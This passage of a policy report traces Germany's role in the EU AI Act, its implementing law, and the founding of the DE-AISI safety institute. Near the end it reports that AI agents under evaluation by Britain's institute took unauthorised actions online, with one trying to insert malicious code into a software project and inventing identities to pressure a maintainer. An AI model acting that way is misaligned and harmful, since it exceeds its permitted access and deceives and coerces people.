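| Codes | The main instrument | One way for developers to show that they comply with the law |

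Germany failed to prevent the stricter tier and binding duties, but got part of what it wanted on transparency and codes. As the deal took shape, one expert at a Science Media Center press briefing (2023) concluded that the three countries' "fundamental opposition" had apparently failed, and welcomed the failure. The expert thought self-regulation would not work because a company could withdraw, as Elon Musk had done with Twitter.

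The member states still had to approve the text, and Wissing withheld his support until the end of January 2024. According to Bertuzzi (2024), the German government was no longer united on AI regulation, and Wissing was isolated within the coalition. France also had objections, but Germany's decision to support the text tipped the balance towards approval.

The German AI industry association KI Bundesverband (2024) criticised several points of the Act, especially its definition of AI, but asked whether rejecting the Act might do more damage. Companies could have faced months of uncertainty, because European elections were coming and a new Commission would follow.

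Wissing gave way on 30 January but did not say he had changed his mind about regulating models. He called the result an "acceptable compromise" and said he had secured improvements for small and medium-sized businesses, although Ersen (2024) reported that he gave no details. In a statement quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2024), he said he had campaigned for more innovation-friendly rules "until the very end" and that Germany would now use all the room the Act left to avoid double regulation.

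Habeck sounded more satisfied. When the member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the Act on 2 February, he said that long and intensive negotiations had ended successfully, according to the economics ministry, BMWK (2024). The Social Democrats Marvi and Zorn (2024), in *„Ja“ zum europäischen AI Act*, were relieved that the government had united behind a law they considered necessary to protect people from discrimination and surveillance.

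Wissing's former party, the Free Democrats (FDP), kept making this argument. On 10 February 2025, as the Paris summit opened, its parliamentary leader, Christian Dürr, demanded that basic AI models be exempt from regulation and that only finished products fall under the Act, according to the FDP's *Deutschland droht den Anschluss zu verlieren* (2025).

### Wildberger and the changes to the Act

The Merz government focused on lightening the existing law. At a Franco-German summit on digital sovereignty in November 2025, Chancellor Friedrich Merz said unnecessary EU digital regulation "must not hinder European innovative strength", according to the German Federal Government's *Starting signal for a more independent Europe* (2025). The next day, the Commission published its "AI omnibus", a package of amendments to the Act.

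On 20 March 2026, digital minister Karsten Wildberger told the Bundestag about a founder from Munich whose AI made production up to 20 per cent more efficient. He said her first customer was in the United States because the legal framework there was faster and simpler. Wildberger (2026), in *zur Durchführung der EU-Verordnung über KI*, warned that if Europe tried to regulate away every risk in advance, others would set the standards. He called for "smart regulation" that makes innovation possible.

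This is close to Wissing's economic argument, but Wildberger did not revive the demand to leave models unregulated. He also called safety "our moat" and expected trustworthiness to become a decisive advantage in healthcare, public administration and industry. In 2023, Bengio and his co-authors had made much the same case for regulating models. A month before the speech, in the AI pact with India, Wildberger had warned only of "unnecessary and restrictive" rules.

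Wildberger told the Bundestag that the government was pressing for improvements to the Act and taking an active part in the omnibus talks. He did not say which provisions it wanted to change, and he neither asked for a delay nor ruled one out.

One dispute was over how the Act should cover AI in products such as machinery. The Act lists EU product laws in two groups. Its high-risk rules apply directly to products in the first group, but most requirements for products in the second, such as cars and aircraft, have to come through the separate laws for those products. In an *Offener Brief* (2026) of 11 March, a group of organisations opposed moving high-risk products into the second group. They feared fragmented rules, new legal uncertainty and higher long-term costs for companies. The letter alone does not establish that Germany supported the move.

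#### Which deadlines apply in December 2026?

The Act's bans have applied since February 2025. Its duties for new general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025, although companies had asked for a two-year pause on both these duties and the high-risk rules, as Sifted reported in July 2025. The Commission has been able to fine model developers since August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 must comply by August 2027.

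The date for high-risk uses, originally August 2026 under the Act, is less certain. The Commission's omnibus proposal would postpone the duties until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A postponement would have had to become law before August 2026 to stop the original date from taking effect. Its final terms have not been confirmed for this report.

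The proposed delay covers the part of the Act that Germany had preferred in 2023. The model duties it had opposed already apply.

### Germany's implementing law

In his March speech, Wildberger introduced a bill that names the authorities responsible for the Act in Germany. Member states were supposed to name theirs by August 2025. The cabinet approved the bill on 11 February 2026, the Bundestag voted on it on 11 June, and it entered into force on 29 July.

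It gives the central role to the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), best known for regulating telecommunications and energy networks. The agency supervises certain AI systems in sensitive areas such as critical infrastructure, education and the management of workers (Bundesnetzagentur 2026). It also receives complaints and coordinates the other authorities. Companies keep their existing supervisors where these have the expertise, so the financial regulator BaFin remains responsible for finance and the states' media authorities for media.

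Wildberger defended this arrangement as a way to avoid a new "AI super-authority" with large overheads. He acknowledged that more centralisation might seem attractive, but said the constitution limited it. The agency also runs an advice service and is to set up a regulatory sandbox, where companies, especially smaller ones, can develop and test AI under supervision before selling it.

Bitkom called the model pragmatic but doubted whether the authorities could cope. In *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026), Bitkom's president Ralf Wintergerst noted that the authorities would get just over 60 additional employees and would need to use AI extensively themselves. He also feared long waits at the independent bodies that have to check many high-risk systems. On the day of the Bundestag vote, Bitkom (2026) warned that Germany's 16 states could each interpret the Act differently, for example when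 their own public bodies use AI that the Federal Network Agency does not supervise.

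## Whether Germany needs its own AI safety institute

Around the time of the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States announced that they would set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test and study the most capable models. Germany had no similar plans at the time. Less than three years later, the Merz government started the German AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI).

### The answer in 2023

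On 15 November 2023, Barbara Benkstein, an AfD member of the Bundestag's digital committee, asked what the government knew about the British and American plans for AI safety institutes, whether it intended to found something comparable, and which existing German body could do the same job. According to the Bundestag transcript, Daniela Kluckert of the digital ministry replied that the government had no information and was not planning anything of the kind. She did not say which existing body might do the work.

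The AfD asked again in writing, and in January 2024 the federal government answered that it was following both countries' approaches to governing AI, including the announcements about the institutes. It said it was pursuing its own approach to regulating and supervising AI within the EU through the AI Act. It again named no German body that could test models.

This answer had some merit, because the AI Act also created an AI Office in Brussels that can evaluate general-purpose models. But even with a law that sets out what developers must do, a government that cannot test models itself has to rely on others to find out what they can do.

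The economics ministry's answer cited the AI Act as Germany's alternative to an institute, although Germany had tried to weaken the Act's rules on models. When the ministry sent the answer on 22 January, Wissing was still withholding his support for the Act.

### What Germany endorsed in Seoul

In May 2024 Germany endorsed the Seoul Declaration and its annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent. The signatories support the development of AI safety institutes and want to build networks between them. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) points out that the annex defines the institutes' job fairly narrowly, as research, testing and guidance on the safety of commercially and publicly available AI systems.

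Advocates of a German institute later treated Germany's Seoul commitment as a promise that Berlin had yet to keep. *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)*, a June 2026 position paper from the digital industry association Bitkom, makes that argument. The commitment was looser than this suggests, because the Seoul texts are not binding and, by Bitkom's own account, Germany had agreed to support safety institutes "and comparable institutions". Olaf Scholz's government could have argued that the AI Office, or an existing German authority, was comparable enough.

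When AI safety institutes formed an international network in November 2024, Germany could take part only indirectly, through the EU's AI Office, because it had no institute of its own. France belonged both in its own right and through the EU, so EU membership did not prevent a country from having a national institute. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (2026), by the political scientist Martin Wählisch, lists the comparable institutes founded in recent years. Of the ten countries that endorsed the Seoul Declaration, only Germany and Italy are missing from the list.

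### The case for a German institute

Campaigners asked for an institute well before the government decided on one. In its Bundestag lobby register entry *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kira, a centre that studies the risks and effects of AI, called for an independent scientific body that would focus on AI-assisted threats to national security and have no regulatory role.

A submission in the same Lobbyregister gives two reasons not to leave the work to the AI Office. First, the office has no mandate for national security. Second, it is a regulator that can fine AI companies, and they may be more willing to share sensitive information with a body that only advises.

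Pralle and colleagues point out that the AI Act defines systemic risk by its effects on the EU market and by harm that can spread at scale, not by how exposed a single member state is. A model that made it easier to attack one type of German control system might therefore worry the German government much more than the EU. Until Germany can test for such risks itself, it depends on what foreign institutes are willing to share.

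Bitkom also thought Germany was poorly prepared for advances in AI, partly because the government lacked a detailed enough picture of what frontier models can do. It wanted the institute to test models under controlled conditions and report regularly to the chancellery, the National Security Council and the ministries for digital affairs, the interior and defence. The institute would warn the government early about capabilities that might make new attacks possible, but would not fight off attacks itself.

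#### Was the BSI already doing this?

The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's cybersecurity authority, already had AI expertise. According to Euro Security's *Germany establishes centre of excellence for AI security* (2026), the BSI had done most of the country's AI security work until then. A new institute might duplicate that work and compete for the same few specialists.

Bitkom wanted a clear division of responsibilities between the institute, the BSI and the Federal Network Agency to avoid duplication. But it also wanted the institute to study risks well outside ordinary cybersecurity, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI and mass manipulation. The BSI's knowledge of networks and software is useful for only part of that work.

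The objection is stronger against a new authority than against the work itself. France's institute, INESIA, brings together four existing organisations without being a separate legal entity, as Wählisch notes. The German government wanted the additional expertise but also drew first on agencies it already had, which suggests that it partly accepted the objection.

### How the decision came about

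In April 2026 the British institute evaluated Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, and found that it could exploit security weaknesses. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many other countries were now very interested in learning from the institute. She named Germany, France and Canada as partners (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

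A public debate followed in Germany about whether attackers could use Mythos against the country's financial system. Wählisch credits this debate with bringing the idea of an institute to wider attention. On 8 June the National Security Council, in which the chancellor and senior ministers coordinate security policy, decided to set up an institute.

Mythos probably hastened the decision. According to Pralle and colleagues, the decision seems to refer mainly to the cybersecurity challenges of advanced models, which fits the debate that spring. But Mythos cannot be the whole explanation, since campaigners had been making the case for more than a year and Germany had endorsed the Seoul texts two years earlier.

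The institute was also to examine whether Germany had suitable laws for a crisis, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Digital minister Karsten Wildberger named the British institute as the model and promised "top expertise", as DPA's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026) reports. He wanted specialists who could test new models quickly and advise the government on the results.

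Several cities then competed for the institute. Bavaria campaigned for Munich, and the Saarland offered to cover the rent for a time if it came to Saarbrücken. The government chose Berlin, reportedly to keep it close to the ministries. The institute formally started work on 31 August without a photo call or much ceremony, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). A ministry spokesperson had reportedly confirmed several weeks earlier that the institute's core was already operating.

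### The agreements with France and Britain

Germany had found partners for the institute before it formally opened. On 17 July 2026 the French and German governments agreed that INESIA and "its German counterpart" would exchange expertise and share best practices. The conclusions of the Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026) contain only three sentences on this cooperation and more on building frontier AI in Europe, for which both governments promised computing power, research and investment to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers.

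The agreement with Britain is more detailed. In the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, the two governments promise to share methods for evaluating advanced models, including their effects on cybersecurity. They also plan to align research priorities and let their teams learn from each other. Germany's digital and interior ministries will take part along with the new institute.

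Wildberger was careful to fit the cooperation into EU law, calling it "open by design" and saying it reflected Germany's EU membership and the powers of the AI Office. That was a sensible precaution, because Britain is outside the EU and the AI Office supervises the models that the two institutes want to study.

Neither agreement includes a budget or commits anyone to a particular test. For now, they benefit Germany by letting it learn from its partners' experience, especially that of the British institute, which has been hiring and testing since 2023.

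It is unconfirmed whether Germany also joined the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. The Next Web reported that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies had signed it.

### Wildberger and Dobrindt on loss of control

In August, the government gave reasons for the institute that went beyond the cybersecurity worries of the spring. When the digital ministry announced the launch, it cited recent AI safety incidents and increasingly concrete risks from loss of control, according to famesystems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026). The ministry also said that very capable models could threaten the digital environment and the resilience of the economy, society and democracy.

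Wildberger argued that Germany needed an institute that could move as fast as the technology. Interior minister Alexander Dobrindt, whose ministry oversees the BSI, said AI had to remain controllable even as Germany tried to keep up with its rapid progress, according to the business site Invest in Berlin.

A month later, Wildberger cited a growing number of incidents with AI that acts autonomously, warned of the technology's risks, and called on AI companies to provide more safety (*Wildberger fordert mehr Sicherheit von KI-Unternehmen*, 2026).

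Two weeks after the 2023 Bletchley summit, Benjamin Brake of the digital ministry told the Bundestag's digital committee that some of the risks discussed at the summit might be much further in the future. But by 2026 the ministry was citing loss of control as a reason to build a public institution.

### How the institute works

In its first phase, DE-AISI is a "virtual" institute made up of existing capacity at the BSI and the Federal Network Agency. The two agencies divide security and safety between them, though German uses the word *Sicherheit* for both. The BSI deals with security, meaning the protection of AI systems against attack and manipulation, and with what models can do in cyberattacks. The Federal Network Agency deals with safety, which covers risks from the systems themselves, such as errors and unexpected behaviour.

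The institute evaluates capable models, analyses their effects and advises the government. It has no regulatory powers, so it cannot order a company to change a model or delay a release. In a second phase, the government wants to expand the institute's capacity and range of subjects, and to pass relevant findings on to businesses and civil society. The government has not said when that phase will begin.

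#### A narrow or a broad mandate?

Bitkom wants a research institute to study the threats frontier models pose to national security and sovereignty, with employment, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics left to other bodies. According to Wählisch, researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) want the institute to also cover privacy, ethics, human oversight, and AI in workplaces, healthcare, public services and policing.

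The disagreement over the institute's mandate resembles the one at Bletchley, where civil-society groups complained that governments were neglecting people whom AI was already harming. A broad mandate would address that complaint, but the case for starting with a narrow one is stronger, at least while the institute is small. Under the AI Act, several German authorities already supervise the uses of AI that worried those groups, whereas hardly anyone in the German government was testing frontier models for the dangers that ministers had described in Seoul.

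Even an institute with a narrow mandate would have to decide which models to test. Pralle and colleagues warn against looking only at general-purpose models that pose systemic risk under the AI Act. A specialised model trained on genetic sequences, for example, might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. But an institute that tried to cover every specialised model could quickly lose its focus.

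#### Money, pay and legal form

The British institute receives £66 million a year, which Bitkom converts to just over €76 million. Most German proposals range from €60 million, about a fifth less than the British budget, to at least €75 million, which would nearly match it.

However, Bitkom's €75 million would apply only after two years. For the first two years it asked for at least €100 million in total, or about €50 million a year, roughly two-thirds of what Britain spends. It also wanted the government to release the money only as the institute hired leading specialists.

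| | British institute | DE-AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2023 | 31 August 2026 |
| Annual budget | £66 million | Not announced; proposals of €60–75 million |
| Staff | More than 250 | Not announced |
| Legal form | Part of the science and technology ministry | Virtual institute run by two agencies; permanent form undecided |
| Power to regulate | None | None |

These German figures are only proposals. According to famesystems, the two ministries responsible did not announce a budget or a number of posts at the launch, and had not answered an inquiry about them by 1 September. As of early December 2026, no official figure for either is confirmed.

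More funding alone would not solve the staffing problem, because a German rule, the *Besserstellungsverbot*, normally prevents bodies that depend on federal funding from paying their employees more than comparable federal staff. AI safety specialists can earn much more elsewhere, and one payroll company found that their pay has risen by 45 per cent since 2023. Britain lets its institute pay more than the rest of the civil service.

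Pralle and colleagues and Bitkom both favour a limited company (GmbH) owned entirely by the federal government. The precedent is SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation. A 2023 law allows SPRIND to decide to pay staff above the usual limit where there are compelling reasons. It can also carry forward 30 per cent of its annual federal funding and move that money between approved purposes as its projects change. An institute whose research priorities may shift within months could benefit from the same freedom.

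SPRIND has these benefits because of its special law, so turning the institute into a company would not automatically bring them. Bitkom thought that a cabinet decision could create the company quickly, but that the pay exemption and later access to classified material would need legislation. In July 2026 the government told parliament that it could not yet give details of the institute's permanent legal form.

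Bitkom considered the most important appointment to be a technical director with a top international reputation, who could then attract a strong founding team. The British institute recruited leading researchers within its first eleven weeks, with personal help from the prime minister. A virtual institute with no announced budget and no settled legal form has less to offer a director of that standing.

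#### Will companies share unreleased models?

An institute learns most if it can test a model before release, while the developer can still change it. DE-AISI cannot demand this access. Bitkom argued that companies give the British institute early access because its expertise is useful to them, so a strong research record would encourage them to do the same in Germany. But a new institute needs early access to build that record. Even the British institute may find pre-release access difficult to get, according to Pralle and colleagues.

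Wählisch also warns that an institute may lose a company's cooperation if it criticises the company too harshly. Companies, meanwhile, can advertise that a government tested their model and withhold what the testers found or what changed as a result.

Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026, AI agents that the British institute was evaluating took unauthorised actions on the open internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The institute had given the agents internet access without actively monitoring them. It found and disclosed the incident itself, then set out to change its procedures. DE-AISI has no confirmed evaluation of its own yet, so it can still adopt stricter controls before it runs similar tests.

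#### Advice and enforcement under one roof

The greatest weakness of the first phase is that the institute consists of two authorities with enforcement powers. The BSI can enforce rules on information security, and the Federal Network Agency is Germany's main supervisor under the AI Act.

Pralle and colleagues describe how this could deter developers. In their example, a company voluntarily tells DE-AISI about a dangerous flaw in an unreleased model. The Federal Network Agency learns of it and, if it needs help with its own supervisory work, asks the European Commission to use its powers against the company. Developers who expect this may prefer to share nothing. Pralle and colleagues suggest that DE-AISI give the BSI and the Federal Network Agency only general findings about risks, without confidential details about individual developers.

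That is hard while those two authorities make up the institute. The government has said clearly that DE-AISI does not regulate, but a company will also want to know whether the people who see its information work with those who enforce the law. Separate teams and written limits on sharing information would be more convincing than the government's statement alone.

Too strict a separation would also be a problem, because findings that never leave the institute may change nothing. Wählisch asks what happens when the institute finds a serious threat, which authority can then demand a correction, and when the public should learn of it. The government could meet both concerns by deciding which findings are serious enough for the institute to pass on, and telling developers what these are before they hand over a model.
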